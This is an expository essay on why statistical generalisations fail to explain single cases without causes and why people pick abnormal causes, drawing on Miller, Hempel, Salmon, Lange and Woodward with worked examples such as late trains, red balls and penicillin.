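# Why statistical generalisations need causal explanations, and why unusual events are chosen as explanations

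## The two claims and the terms they use

Philosophers usually take an explanation of an event to be an answer to why it happened, but not every true answer explains it. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species correctly without explaining anything a biologist would want explained. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what such a description lacks, and psychologists have tested which answers people give and which they accept. Two claims from this work are about probability, and both go against the natural thought that the more probable explanation is the better one.

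One claim, here called the *generalisation claim*, is that citing how often something happens in a group does not explain a particular case unless one also gives the causes of that frequency. Suppose a commuter asks why the 8.15 was late this morning, and a fellow passenger tells her that trains on this line are usually late. That may be true, and it may make her less surprised, but she still does not know what held the train up. She would learn more from hearing that the line narrows to a single track at the bridge and that trains queue there every morning.

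The other claim, the *abnormality claim*, is that people who already know several causes of an event usually cite the abnormal one. The psychologists Ozdemir and Walker illustrate this in *Does normality influence children’s causal selections?* with an office worker, Cooper, who enjoys his coffee only if it has both sugar and cream. The office kitchen always has sugar but rarely has cream. One morning it has both, and Cooper is happy. Adults given cases like this tend to say that the cream explains his happiness, although he needed the sugar just as much.

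The claim includes the word "usually" because the preference for unusual causes can reverse. Cooper's coffee has a *conjunctive* structure, meaning that the effect occurs only if all the causes are present. His colleague Diane is happy with sugar alone, cream alone or both, so hers has a *disjunctive* structure, in which any one of the causes is enough. When Diane gets both, people tend to pick the sugar, the normal cause, as the explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites five studies, published between 2015 and 2023, in support of this reversal. The evidence is also narrower than the claim's general wording suggests, because most of the research has used a small range of scenarios in which two things happen at the same time, according to *Who Caused It?* (2025).

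Both claims predate Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which put them side by side. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought that people who build AI systems were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His survey first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. The generalisation claim comes under one of its four opening findings, "Probabilities probably don't matter", where Miller uses Josephson and Josephson's example of a bag of red balls and his own example of an exam in which most students scored about 50%. The abnormality claim belongs with his finding that people select one or two causes out of very many. It goes back to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, and Miller takes it from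 the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski, who applied it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Miller's heading is stronger than the text directly beneath it, where he grants that truth and likelihood are important. He denies only that *referring* to probabilities works as well as referring to causes. He also calls a generalisation without its causes "unsatisfying", which could mean that it fails to explain or merely that people dislike it as an answer. Argument has to settle whether it explains, while only experiments can show whether people accept it, and the two answers could differ.

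### What is to be explained, and what explains it

Philosophers use the Latin terms *explanandum* for what is to be explained and *explanans* for what someone offers to explain it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the terms their modern definitions in 1948. For the commuter, the explanandum is that the 8.15 was late this morning, and the explanans she got was that trains on this line are usually late.

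An explanandum can be a particular event or a general pattern, and the generalisation claim depends on distinguishing the two. "Why was this train late?" is a different question from "Why are trains on this line usually late?" The passenger's remark answers neither, because it only states the pattern that an answer to the second would have to explain.

A *statistical generalisation* states how often a property occurs in a group, and an *instance* is a single case that falls under it. A statement about all members of a group counts as the limiting case, with a frequency of 100 per cent. In Hempel's example, every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, but one cannot explain why a particular member is bald by pointing out that he sits on the board. Yet Hempel thought that one can explain why a sample of gas expanded by citing the generalisation that all gases expand when heated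 under constant pressure. He thought the difference was that the generalisation about gases is a law of nature, while the one about the board is only accidentally true, though he never found a definition of "law" that satisfied him.

Many writers add that when people ask why something happened, they are implicitly asking why it happened *rather than* something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do either. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that there is always a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask how a fact came about simply out of curiosity, and that they ask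 for a contrast mainly when something unexpected has happened.

The foil is easy to confuse with the imagined alternative used to test for causes. In this example the foil is the door staying shut, which replaces the *effect*. To test whether the heat was a cause, we replace the *cause* by imagining a cool room, and ask whether Elizabeth would still have opened the door.

### What counts as a cause

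The theory of causation that fits most of the work on these two claims is the interventionist theory, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or the probabilities of E's values. Including probabilities lets smoking count as a cause of lung cancer even though many smokers never get the disease.

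The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer reading and the chance of a storm, so readings and storms are correlated. If an experimenter instead sets the needle by hand to randomly chosen positions, the correlation disappears, because pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm. The reading therefore does not cause storms, even though it normally predicts them well.

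The randomising device matters because, if the experimenter instead looked up the pressure and set the dial to match, readings and storms would still go together, and the dial would look like a cause. An intervention has to be "surgical", so that any change in E comes about only through C.

By this test, the sugar in Cooper's coffee is as much a cause of his happiness as the cream, because he would not be happy if either were missing. The definition identifies causes without ranking them, so the abnormality claim has something to add.

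### Finding, selecting and judging

That list can be very long. When Hilton mapped the causal chain in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, he found more than 20 events and 30 causes. No one explaining the accident would list them all. The philosopher N. R. Hanson imagined a death on the road for which four people give different causes, all of which may be right: the physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake, and the civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning.

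Miller separates three tasks involved in explaining an event. Someone has to *find* its causes, by inference or by imagining how things would have gone otherwise. The explainer then has to *select* which causes to cite. Finally, the person who asked has to *judge* the explanation. Its simplicity, how much it covers, and its fit with what the person already believes all affect this judgement.

Hilton uses two terms to distinguish finding causes from selecting among them. *Discounting* a candidate means coming to doubt that it was a cause because another candidate now looks more likely. *Backgrounding* it means accepting that it was a cause but leaving it out of the explanation. The commuter's friend might discount a signal fault on hearing that the signals were working, whereas he backgrounds the fact that the train has a driver.

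In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward argues that selection must be a separate step, because people need a set of causally relevant factors before they can select one. Children's answers support this. When Ozdemir and Walker asked five- to seven-year-olds which of two objects explained why a music box played or stayed silent, 24 of the 36 children in the first experiment initially said "both" and chose one only when pressed.

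There is also evidence that normality can affect the choice among causes without affecting what people count as a cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, no matter which of them throws rocks more often. Woodward reports then-unpublished experiments by Cheng and colleagues that used simulated collisions with this structure. Participants gave the first object the highest possible rating and the other one zero, whatever the base rates. When people choose between causes, they rate the favoured cause higher, but typically neither rating reaches the top or the bottom of the scale.

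For a long time philosophers did not try to explain why people select one cause over the others. John Stuart Mill thought this selection had no scientific basis, and David Lewis called it "invidious discrimination" in 1973 and declined to discuss it. Woodward thinks this dismissal was a mistake, or at least an exaggeration, because people's selections follow regular patterns. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) introduces the problem with a forest fire, where people readily name the lightning as the cause rather than the oxygen in the air.

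The generalisation claim concerns what can count as an explanans, the part of an explanation that explains. A frequency alone does not qualify because it does not identify a cause. The abnormality claim applies later, once the causes have been found, and concerns which of them people select as the explanation. One could consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

Something is abnormal when it departs from a norm. A *statistical* norm is what usually happens, such as an office kitchen having no cream. A *prescriptive* norm is what ought to happen. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) counts morals, laws, institutional policies and the proper functioning of machines as prescriptive norms. The car that runs a red light in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* is therefore abnormal even at a junction where drivers often run red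 lights.

### Two roles for probability

Probability can enter an explanation in two ways. It can express how confident the speaker is about the cause, as in "It was probably a signal fault." It can also be offered as the explanation itself, as when someone explains a late train by saying "Nine trains in ten on this line are late." In the second case, the speaker may be entirely certain of the figure.

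The generalisation claim concerns the probabilities used in explanations. If "nine in ten" fails to explain why the 8.15 was late, "ten in ten" fails too, as it did for the bald school board. Hempel held that an explanation should show that the event was to be expected, and that a statistical explanation of a single event is good to the extent that it makes the event highly probable. He required the statistics to have the standing of a law, so he need not have accepted the passenger's remark about the trains. But the generalisation claim still conflicts with his view, because it denies that a higher probability makes for a better explanation even when there is such a law.

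The abnormality claim concerns which true explanation to prefer. Miller follows Hilton in holding that an explanation must be true, or at least likely, but that this does not determine which of the qualifying explanations is best. Hence people prefer to explain the loss of Challenger by faulty seals, which were only a likely cause, rather than by the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was certainly a cause.

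How often a cause is present differs from how likely it is to have been a cause on a particular day. Cream is rare in Cooper's office, but on the morning in question it was certainly in his cup and he certainly needed it. "Because of the cream" and "because of the sugar" are therefore equally safe answers. The preference for cream shows that people rank explanations by something other than certainty, not that they like doubtful explanations. It also shows that they do not favour a cause for being common, at least when the effect needed both causes.

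People still give some weight to how likely an explanation is to be true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. When Lombrozo supplied figures that made the combination *more* likely, fewer people chose the single disease, but many still did, and the combination had to be much more likely before people switched. The preference weakened again when she stated the joint probability so that participants didn't have to calculate it. People may therefore seem indifferent to probability partly because they find the arithmetic difficult.

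## Whether a generalisation explains the cases that fall under it

Someone takes a ball from a bag that holds only red balls. If she asks why she drew a red ball, "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a good answer. If she asks why this ball is red, that answer is useless, and "Because someone painted it" would be better. The example comes from John and Susan Josephson, and Miller uses it to support the generalisation claim. The Josephsons distinguish an observed fact (the ball is red) from the event of observing it (a red ball came out of the bag).

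In the same way, the interventionist test separates the question of why she drew a red ball from the question of why that ball is red. If someone had emptied the bag and refilled it with blue balls before the draw, she would have drawn a blue one, so the contents of the bag were a cause of her drawing a red one. But the ball she actually drew would still have been red, so the contents were not a cause of its colour. Even replacing one of a hundred red balls with a blue one lowers the chance of drawing red from 1 to 0.99, which is enough to make the contents a cause on Woodward's definition, but it does not change the colour of the other ninety-nine.

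The one other way to make "All the balls in the bag are red" false is to paint this ball blue. Painting changes the ball's colour directly, and the generalisation becomes false as a result. A proper intervention has to change the effect through the supposed cause. That cannot happen here, because the ball's colour is part of what the generalisation is about.

People can easily confuse the two questions, since someone who asks "Why is this ball red?" might have been hoping for a blue one. She is then asking why she has this ball in her hand rather than a blue one, and the contents of the bag do explain that. They don't explain why this same ball is red rather than another colour.

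Miller adds an example of his own. A student asks her teacher why she got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% would not satisfy her. It would help to hear why most students got that score, and it would help more to hear why she did. Miller gives no causes, but suppose the lecturer skipped a topic that made up half the exam. The teacher could explain the class's scores by pointing to the skipped topic, and the student's own score by adding that she left the last four questions blank because she had never come across that topic.

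If the examiner marks each script on its merits, she would still have scored 50% even if everyone else had scored 80%. If the examiner grades on a curve, the other students' marks partly determine hers, so citing them helps explain it. But then the explanation consists of *other people's* marks and a grading rule, not her own mark. The claim about generalisations concerns the more usual case, where the generalisation is connected to the instance only by including it.

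### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind these examples has four steps:

1. Whatever explains a particular fact must be something that the fact depends on.
2. A generalisation consists partly of its own instances.
3. So a generalisation cannot, by itself, be what one of its instances depends on.
4. Whatever produced the instances can be.

Some philosophers do not accept that explaining a fact means citing something it depends on. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, lists the main alternatives: we come to understand a phenomenon by learning that it was likely, finding it familiar, relating it to something we already understand, or unifying it with other things we accept. Hempel's view is of the first kind and has its own problems. Unification matters most here because some philosophers use it to defend the explanatory power of regularities.

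Everyday speech also seems to supply counterexamples. The philosopher Duguid imagines a student who explains sitting in the back row by saying that all the cool kids sit there, which sounds like an ordinary explanation. Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, suggests two readings. The student may be a cool kid who sits there for whatever reason the others do, in which case the generalisation points towards the explanation but isn't part of it. Or the student may not be a cool kid, but want to look like one and know where they sit. In that case the others' habits are a cause, through the student's knowledge of them.

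Similarly, a commuter who hears that trains on her line are usually late learns a little about the cause of her delay. It is more likely to be something recurrent and less likely to be a fallen tree. This may be why such answers do not sound absurd.

The premise that a generalisation consists partly of its instances is plainly true when the generalisation is about *all* members of a group, because a single exception would falsify it. A generalisation about "most" members depends less on each instance. Suppose that 140 of 200 students scored within five marks of 50%. If one of those 140 had scored 80% instead, 139 would have scored in that range, and it would still be true that most did. Her actual mark helps to make the generalisation true but is not necessary for its truth.

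An argument from the philosopher Fred Dretske suggests that the charge of circularity largely applies to merely statistical generalisations too. In a 1977 passage that Lange quotes, Dretske compares explaining an instance by a generalisation to deriving Q from "P and Q". The statement about the exam results likewise combines this student's mark with the other 199. Her mark cannot explain itself, and the other marks had no influence on it. If neither part explains her mark, it is hard to see how the two together could, whether the generalisation is about all of the students or only most of them.

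It is hard to see how a generalisation could explain the cases that fall under it, though perhaps it can. Someone who thinks that explaining facts means unifying them will say that a pattern in exam marks adds something the separate marks lack. That reply has little appeal for exam results but much more for laws of nature.

### Laws of nature as regularities

A chemist drops a sodium salt into a flame, and the flame burns yellow. She explains the colour by citing the salt and the law that all flames burn yellow when a sodium salt is added. If the law is just a regularity, it seems that a generalisation can help explain its instances after all.

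Philosophers call the view that laws are regularities *Humean*, after David Hume. In David Lewis's version, the world is fundamentally a "mosaic" of particular facts, such as this flame burning yellow here and now. Some summaries of the mosaic would be simple but cover little, while others would cover a lot but be too complicated. The laws are the regularities in the summary that best balances simplicity and coverage, which Lewis calls the best system. That system would not include the regularity that everyone on Hempel's school board is bald.

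Dretske, and later David Armstrong, objected that no generalisation can explain its instances. Lange also rejects the Humean view, but he pointed out in 1992 that this objection assumes what it needs to prove. A Humean law is a regularity that belongs to the best system, and belonging to that system might be what gives it explanatory power. Tim Maudlin sharpened the objection in 2007, arguing that if the laws are what they are because of the mosaic of particular facts, they cannot also explain that mosaic.

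Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that this confuses two kinds of explanation. A *metaphysical* explanation states what makes something the case. For example, many yellow flames together make it a law that sodium-salted flames burn yellow. A *scientific* explanation states why an event happened. Each flame helps to explain the law metaphysically, and the law explains the flame scientifically. Loewer sees no circle in this, because the two explanatory relations are different.

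Lange tried to connect the two halves in 2013 with a principle of transitivity. If a fact helps to make a regularity a law, and that law scientifically explains an event, then the fact also helps to explain the event scientifically. On this principle, this yellow flame would help to explain itself, which is impossible, because it helps to make the regularity a law and the law explains it.

Bhogal (2020) and Duguid (2021) rejected the principle. On their view, a law explains an event by fitting it into a pattern that covers many events. The individual flames that make up the law don't form that pattern when taken separately, so there is no reason for the law's explanatory power to pass down to any one of them. This reply seems fair, at least if one accepts their view of scientific explanation.

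The argument that Lange published in 2023 is designed to get round it by using metaphysical explanation at both steps:

- This flame's burning yellow helps to make it a law that all sodium-salted flames burn yellow.
- Its being a law is what gives this regularity the power to explain why this flame burns yellow.
- So this flame's burning yellow helps to give the regularity the power to explain that very fact.

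Most philosophers who work on metaphysical explanation accept that it is transitive, so Humeans cannot object that the argument mixes two kinds of explanation. They could still object to its contrasts, as Hicks did in 2021 in response to an earlier version. Hicks argued that the flame explains why the regularity is a law rather than *false*, whereas the regularity's explanatory power depends on its being a law rather than an *accident*. Lange answers that one more yellow flame gives the regularity more to cover. This strengthens the case for including it in the best system even if we assume it is true, so "rather than an accident" is the right contrast in both steps.

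He concedes in a footnote that perhaps no single flame makes a difference, because there are plenty of others. He thinks each one still helps, presumably as one vote helps towards a landslide. This is a weaker kind of help than an interventionist would require. If this flame had behaved differently, the regularity would be false, but if it had never existed, the law would very likely still be a law. Those who think of dependence as making a difference may therefore find the circularity rather weak.

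If there is a circle here, it is indirect, because the flame only helps give the law the power to explain the flame. Lange still considers such a circle vicious, and compares it with Max Black's attempt in 1954 to justify induction by its own record. Black argued that a rule of inductive reasoning which has usually worked will probably work next time. He relied on the rule to reach this conclusion, though he did not assume its future success as a premise, and most philosophers think his critics were right to call the argument circular. In Lange's view, a law is something like a rule of inference, and it cannot get its power to explain from a fact that it explains.

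A Humean can answer that the flame does not depend on the law, and that scientific explanation does not require such dependence. Duguid writes that "Humean laws are not responsible for anything!" Lange thinks this concedes the point, since an "explanation" that is not responsible for what it explains is one in name only. He adds that the famous unifications in science did more than find a common pattern. When the kinetic theory explained Boyle's law, for example, it identified what gases consist of and how their parts behave. It also explained a general regularity rather than any single event. Lange grants, however, that he has no conclusive argument.

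Hicks has suggested instead that the salt explains why the flame is yellow, and the law explains why the salt explains it. The law is then not part of the explanans. Lange thinks this is still circular, because the flame would still help to support its own explanation. Hicks and Wilson have replied that facts about a thing often help to explain why something else explains it. If you step on my tomato plant and its growth is stunted, your stepping on it explains the stunting partly because the branches that died are the ones you stepped on.

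Lange replies by distinguishing two facts about the window. When a rock breaks a window, the fact that the rock touched the window at a certain moment helps to explain why the rock's energy at that moment matters, but this is a different fact from the fact that the window broke. So his opponents have only shown that one fact about a thing can bear on the explanation of another, when they need an example of a fact that bears on its own explanation. His reply seems right, at least for this example.

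If Armstrong is right, a law is a connection between properties and does not consist of its instances, so the argument does not apply to it. If Hicks is right, the salt explains the yellow flame, and the generalisation claim holds even for laws. The claim is threatened only if laws are regularities and also explain events by unifying them. Even then, the exception would cover only regularities that belong to the best summary of the entire world, and "Trains on this line are usually late" would not be one of them.

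### What a generalisation does explain

Another reason to think that generalisations explain their instances comes from how we form them. After seeing many ravens, all of them black, we infer that all ravens are black. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that this sort of reasoning is *inference to the best explanation*, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. On this account, we may infer "All A's are B's" when it is the best explanation of why all the observed A's are B's (Aizawa 2025, *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*). If generalisations could not explain the observed cases, Harman's account would make much ordinary reasoning unjustified.

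Robert Ennis objected in 1968 that "All ravens are black" is a poor explanation of why the ravens one happened to see were black. Weintraub agrees. She points out that Harman counts every merit of a hypothesis, including its simplicity and plausibility, towards how well it explains, which makes it too easy for a generalisation to qualify as an explanation. She also does not think it helps to add that the generalisation is a law. Being told that it is a law of nature that things fall to the ground does not help us understand why they fall, but Newton's laws do. Ravens' genes may explain why they are black, but people were sure that ravens are black long before anyone knew about genes.

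Her own solution keeps Harman's conclusion, but on her account the generalisation explains a fact about us, namely that we have met only black ravens. She illustrates this with an urn, like the Josephsons' bag, from which someone draws a large number of balls, all of them red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which all elephants being grey would explain why you have seen so many grey ones and no others.

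The Josephsons needed their distinction for a similar purpose. Legg (1996), in *Review of "Abductive Inference"*, sets out the pattern of reasoning behind their 1994 book. One starts with some data, finds a hypothesis that would explain them, checks that no other hypothesis explains them as well as it does, and concludes that the hypothesis is probably true. John Josephson later applied this pattern to generalisations in a chapter whose title states his conclusion, *Smart Inductive Generalizations are Abductions* (2000). The pattern fits the bag example only if the data are the draws. Suppose we have drawn ten red balls in a row, putting each one back. This was certain to happen if the bag holds only red balls, but had a 1 in 1,024 chance if half of them are blue. Neither probability depends on how the balls got their colour.

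Weintraub reached her solution by a less obvious route, by considering gaps in our experience. Most of us have watched many flames from too far away to feel any heat. If we learned from experience simply by counting, each would be a counterexample to "Flames are hot". We ignore them because flames are hot and heat dissipates with distance, which together explain why we feel the heat only sometimes. But if cheese only sometimes gives me a migraine, I can't defend "Cheese always gives me a migraine" by supposing that I have had some migraines without feeling them, because a migraine has to be felt. In both cases we decide what to believe by asking what would explain the experiences we have had.

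We need more than a good explanation of our observations to accept a hypothesis. For example, there might be plenty of white ravens, but only the black ones go where people go. Weintraub accepts that this would perfectly explain why we have seen only black ravens if it were true, and says that we reject it because it is less probable. So probability matters here as a measure of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

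The urn also undermines Hempel's idea that a generalisation must be a law to explain its cases. Weintraub imagines that a random process filled the urn, and all the balls are red purely by accident. This accidental fact explains our run of red draws just as well as a law would, because we drew from this urn and its contents affected what came out.

By the same test, "All ravens are black" covers many more ravens than we need to explain our observations. If every raven in a valley that nobody visits had been white, we would have observed the same things. Only the ravens we could have met explain what we observed. Inferring that the others are black too requires further support, such as a reason to think that the valley is not special.

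If a teacher pulls an exam script at random from a pile and finds a mark of about 50%, the fact that most of the scripts have marks around 50% explains what the teacher found. It doesn't explain why a particular student got about 50%, because the student didn't get her mark by drawing a script from the pile.

### From the cause of a pattern to the single case

Miller's remedy is to explain the generalisation as well. This is a separate task, which Gauderis and Van De Putte (2012), in *Abduction of Generalizations*, think has received too little attention. They study how people form hypotheses to explain, for example, why pineapples taste sweet or why rainbows appear when the sun breaks through the rain. Miller is right that explaining the generalisation would often improve on giving the statistic alone, but it does not always explain the individual case.

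An explanation of a generalisation does not always explain the individual cases that fall under it. Suppose all the balls in a bag are red. If this is because someone tipped red paint into the bag, the paint also explains why each ball is red. If instead someone picked only the red balls from a mixed box, this explains why the bag contains only red balls, but not why any particular ball is red, since each was red before it was picked. Similarly, if the Greensbury School Board had a rule against members with hair, the rule would explain why every member was bald, but not what made any particular member bald.

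So the cause of a pattern explains an instance only if it also produced the property in that instance. The paint gave the ball its colour, whereas the sorting only determined where the ball ended up.

Even if the cause behind a statistical generalisation is of the right kind, it may not have been at work in the case we are asking about. Most of the class may have scored 50% because the lecturer skipped a topic, while this student, who had learned the topic from a textbook, got the same score because they ran out of time. Trains may queue at the single-track bridge every morning, but the 8.15 may have been late today because of a jammed door. The usual cause is a sensible first guess in such cases, but it explains the case only if the guess is correct.

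Some patterns have no common cause at all. If forty trains were late last month for forty unrelated reasons, then explaining why trains on the line are usually late means going through the forty delays. We would have to explain the instances first, and the explanation of the pattern would be their sum. (Regression to the mean is a harder case, because there the statistics seem to do some explaining on their own.)

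Suppose, finally, that the teacher has fully explained the student's 50% by telling her that the lecturer skipped the topic and that she left those questions blank because she had never come across it. If the teacher adds that most of the class did the same, the student learns nothing more about why she got 50%. But she gains a reason to believe the explanation, because skipping the topic should have lowered the others' marks too, and she can check whether it did.

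## Why high probability is not enough and what causes add

Hempel held that we explain an event by using a law to show that it was to be expected. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) describes how this works when the law is only probabilistic.

### Hempel's statistical models

Hempel called statistical explanations *deductive-statistical* when they derive a narrow regularity from wider ones. For example, tails does not become more likely after a run of heads, though gamblers often believe it does. This follows from two laws, that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and that the tosses are independent of each other. The chance of eleven heads in a row is then (1/2)¹¹, and the chance of ten is (1/2)¹⁰. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of another head after ten heads, which is 1/2. This proves a result about tosses in general.

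Hempel needed another model for single events, because a statistical law does not entail what happens in any one case. He called this model *inductive-statistical*. His example is a patient, John Jones, who recovered from a streptococcal infection:

- The probability of recovery for people who have a severe streptococcal infection and take penicillin is close to 1.
- Jones had a severe streptococcal infection and took penicillin.
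- These premises make it practically certain that Jones recovered.

The probability in the law is roughly how often such patients recover in the long run. A second probability measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion about Jones. Hempel proposed that the two should be equal. For example, if an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, the premises support, to degree 0.999, the conclusion that a particular draw was white.

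Hempel required this probability to be fairly close to 1, though he thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. So his model cannot explain why a fair coin landed heads on a particular toss. But it can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since the probability of that is over 0.95.

Hempel saw that high probabilities can conflict. Suppose that 95% of November days in Stanford are warm and sunny. That would seem to explain why 27 November was warm and sunny. But suppose also that the day before was cold and rainy, and that only 20% of days after a cold, rainy day are warm and sunny. If the weather on the 27th had been bad, we could have used these equally true premises to "explain" that instead. Similarly, Jones may have had a strain of streptococcus that resists penicillin, in which case his recovery was unlikely.

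His solution was the *requirement of maximal specificity*. If we explain why a case has property G by saying that it belongs to class F, where the probability of G is r, then the probability of G must also be r in any narrower class within F that we know the case belongs to. (Hempel made an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. Otherwise we could always object that a patient who recovered belongs to the class of patients who recovered, in which the probability of recovery is 1.) The explanation of the weather on 27 November fails this test because we know about the day before.

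A doctor who has never heard of resistant strains can therefore accept an explanation that a better-informed colleague has to reject. Hempel concluded that statistical explanations of single events are always relative to what people know at the time, which isn't true of deductive explanations. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, Hempel (1968) modified the requirement to fix a defect that Richard Grandy had noticed, but he kept the basic idea.

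### Arguments that meet the conditions and explain nothing

In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), the philosopher Wesley Salmon gave some arguments that meet all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. Their premises are true, include a generalisation the argument depends on, leave out no relevant evidence, and either entail the conclusion or make it highly probable.

John Jones took vitamin C and got over his cold within a week, as almost all people who take vitamin C do. This argument has the same form as the penicillin argument, and the probability is just as high. It also meets the requirement of maximal specificity, since we know of no narrower class that Jones belongs to in which colds last longer. But almost all colds clear up within a week whether or not people take vitamin C, so taking it doesn't explain his recovery.

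Henry Kyburg had shown that deductive explanations have the same problem. In his example, a sample of table salt is said to dissolve in water because someone cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. Salmon added the example of John Jones, who is said to avoid pregnancy because he regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, and no man who does so becomes pregnant. Both arguments are logically valid. They automatically meet the requirement of maximal specificity, because if every member of a class has a property, so does every member of any narrower class.

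"All hexed salt dissolves" has no exceptions, and it correctly implies that another spoonful would dissolve if someone hexed it. Hempel could reply that this generalisation is not a law, but without an agreed definition of a law, it is hard to exclude it while keeping his own examples.

The requirement of maximal specificity prevents us from using a class that is too broad, but here the classes are too narrow. Salmon pointed out that Hempel could fix this by requiring the broadest class that meets the condition. We would then have to leave out the vitamin C and say that Jones recovered because almost all colds clear up within a week. That is no better than telling the commuter that trains on her line are usually late. Salmon thought the more basic mistake was treating an explanation as a reason to expect the event, because an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation without weakening the argument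 for expecting the event.

### Statistical relevance

Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite what makes a difference to the probability. We usually ask why something that belongs to a class A has a property B, such as why this patient with a streptococcal infection recovered quickly. A further property C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if and only if

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A).

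Vitamin C fails this test within the class of colds, and spells fail it within the class of salt samples. Penicillin is more complicated. Here are some invented figures for the quick recovery of 1,000 patients:

| | Took penicillin | Took no penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Non-resistant strain | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Resistant strain | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All patients | 380 of 500 (76%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

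Of all patients with a non-resistant strain, 55% recovered quickly, compared with 90% of those who also took penicillin, so penicillin is relevant to quick recovery in this group. It is irrelevant among patients with the resistant strain, because 20% of them recovered quickly whether or not they took it. If one of those patients took penicillin and recovered quickly, the penicillin does not explain the recovery, even though 76% of all patients who took penicillin recovered quickly.

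On Salmon's model, an explanation of one patient's recovery has three parts. It gives the recovery rate for all the patients, 48%. It then divides them into groups that no other relevant property can divide further. Here the two groups are patients with a non-resistant strain who took penicillin, of whom 90% recover, and everyone else, of whom 20% recover. Finally, it says which group the patient belongs to.

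None of these probabilities has to be high. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated latent syphilis develop, and few of them do. Suppose that one person in a hundred has untreated latent syphilis, and that one in ten of those develops paresis. Learning that a man has untreated latent syphilis then raises his probability of paresis from 0.001 to 0.1. We still wouldn't expect him to develop it, so his syphilis cannot explain it on Hempel's model, but it can on Salmon's because it makes paresis more probable.

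Salmon's verdict that syphilis explains the paresis seems right if we are asking why this man has paresis and his healthy neighbour does not. But syphilis does not explain why he has paresis when nine other untreated syphilis patients do not. Perhaps doctors will one day find a further factor that does, and perhaps we accept the syphilis only as part of that fuller explanation.

Salmon answered this suspicion with an example from physics. In an alloy of uranium-238, which is radioactive, and a stable form of lead, one atom decays within a certain minute. Learning that it was a uranium atom helps explain the decay, even though a uranium atom has only a tiny chance of decaying in any given minute. According to physics, nothing further distinguishes the uranium atoms that decay in that minute from those that don't, so there is no fuller explanation to find.

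Salmon went further and held that a factor can explain an event even if it made the event *less* likely. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time, another lands heads only 10% of the time, and a fair coin decides which of the two to toss. The toss lands heads, and the coin tossed was the one that favours tails. Choosing that coin lowered the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon still counted this as an explanation because it gives all the facts that bear on the outcome. If the same coin had landed tails, the same facts would have explained that too.

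It is harder to accept that a coin's bias towards tails explains why it landed heads, since it landed heads despite that bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, that such facts explain why an outcome had a certain probability but not why it happened. We can explain the probability by deduction, so we would not need a special model for improbable events.

### Why relevance is not enough either

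A falling barometer is relevant to storms, but it doesn't cause them. Salmon knew this objection and tried to answer it using probabilities alone. These invented figures cover 1,000 days:

| | Barometer reading falls | Reading does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure falls | storms on 72 of 90 days (80%) | storms on 8 of 10 days (80%) |
| Air pressure does not fall | storms on 1 of 20 days (5%) | storms on 44 of 880 days (5%) |

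There are storms on 12.5% of all days, but on 66% of the days when the barometer reading falls. Once we know whether the air pressure fell, however, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm, which is 80% if the pressure fell and 5% if it didn't. Salmon, following Hans Reichenbach, said that the pressure *screens off* the reading from the storm. The reading does not screen off the pressure from the storm, because on days when the reading falls, the chance of a storm still depends heavily on whether the pressure fell.

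Salmon's rule was that a factor has no explanatory value once another factor screens it off. He hoped this would remove mere symptoms without bringing in a separate idea of causation. But the rule also removes real causes. He applied it to measles, where the presence of the virus screens off both the child's spots, which are a symptom, and her contact with the person who infected her, which is a cause. A parent who asks why she has measles would surely accept "she caught it from her cousin" as an explanation.

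Statistics alone cannot always separate causes from symptoms. Suppose that students who sleep badly tend to get low marks, and that this correlation disappears when we compare students who are in the same mood. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Poor sleep → low mood → low marks.
- Poor sleep ← low mood → low marks.

In one causal structure, a chain, sleeping badly lowers a student's mood, which lowers her marks. In another, low mood is a *common cause* of the bad sleep and the low marks. Both structures imply that sleep and marks are correlated and that mood screens off one from the other. But poor sleep helps to explain a student's low marks only in the chain. If mood is a common cause, a sleeping pill would not raise her marks.

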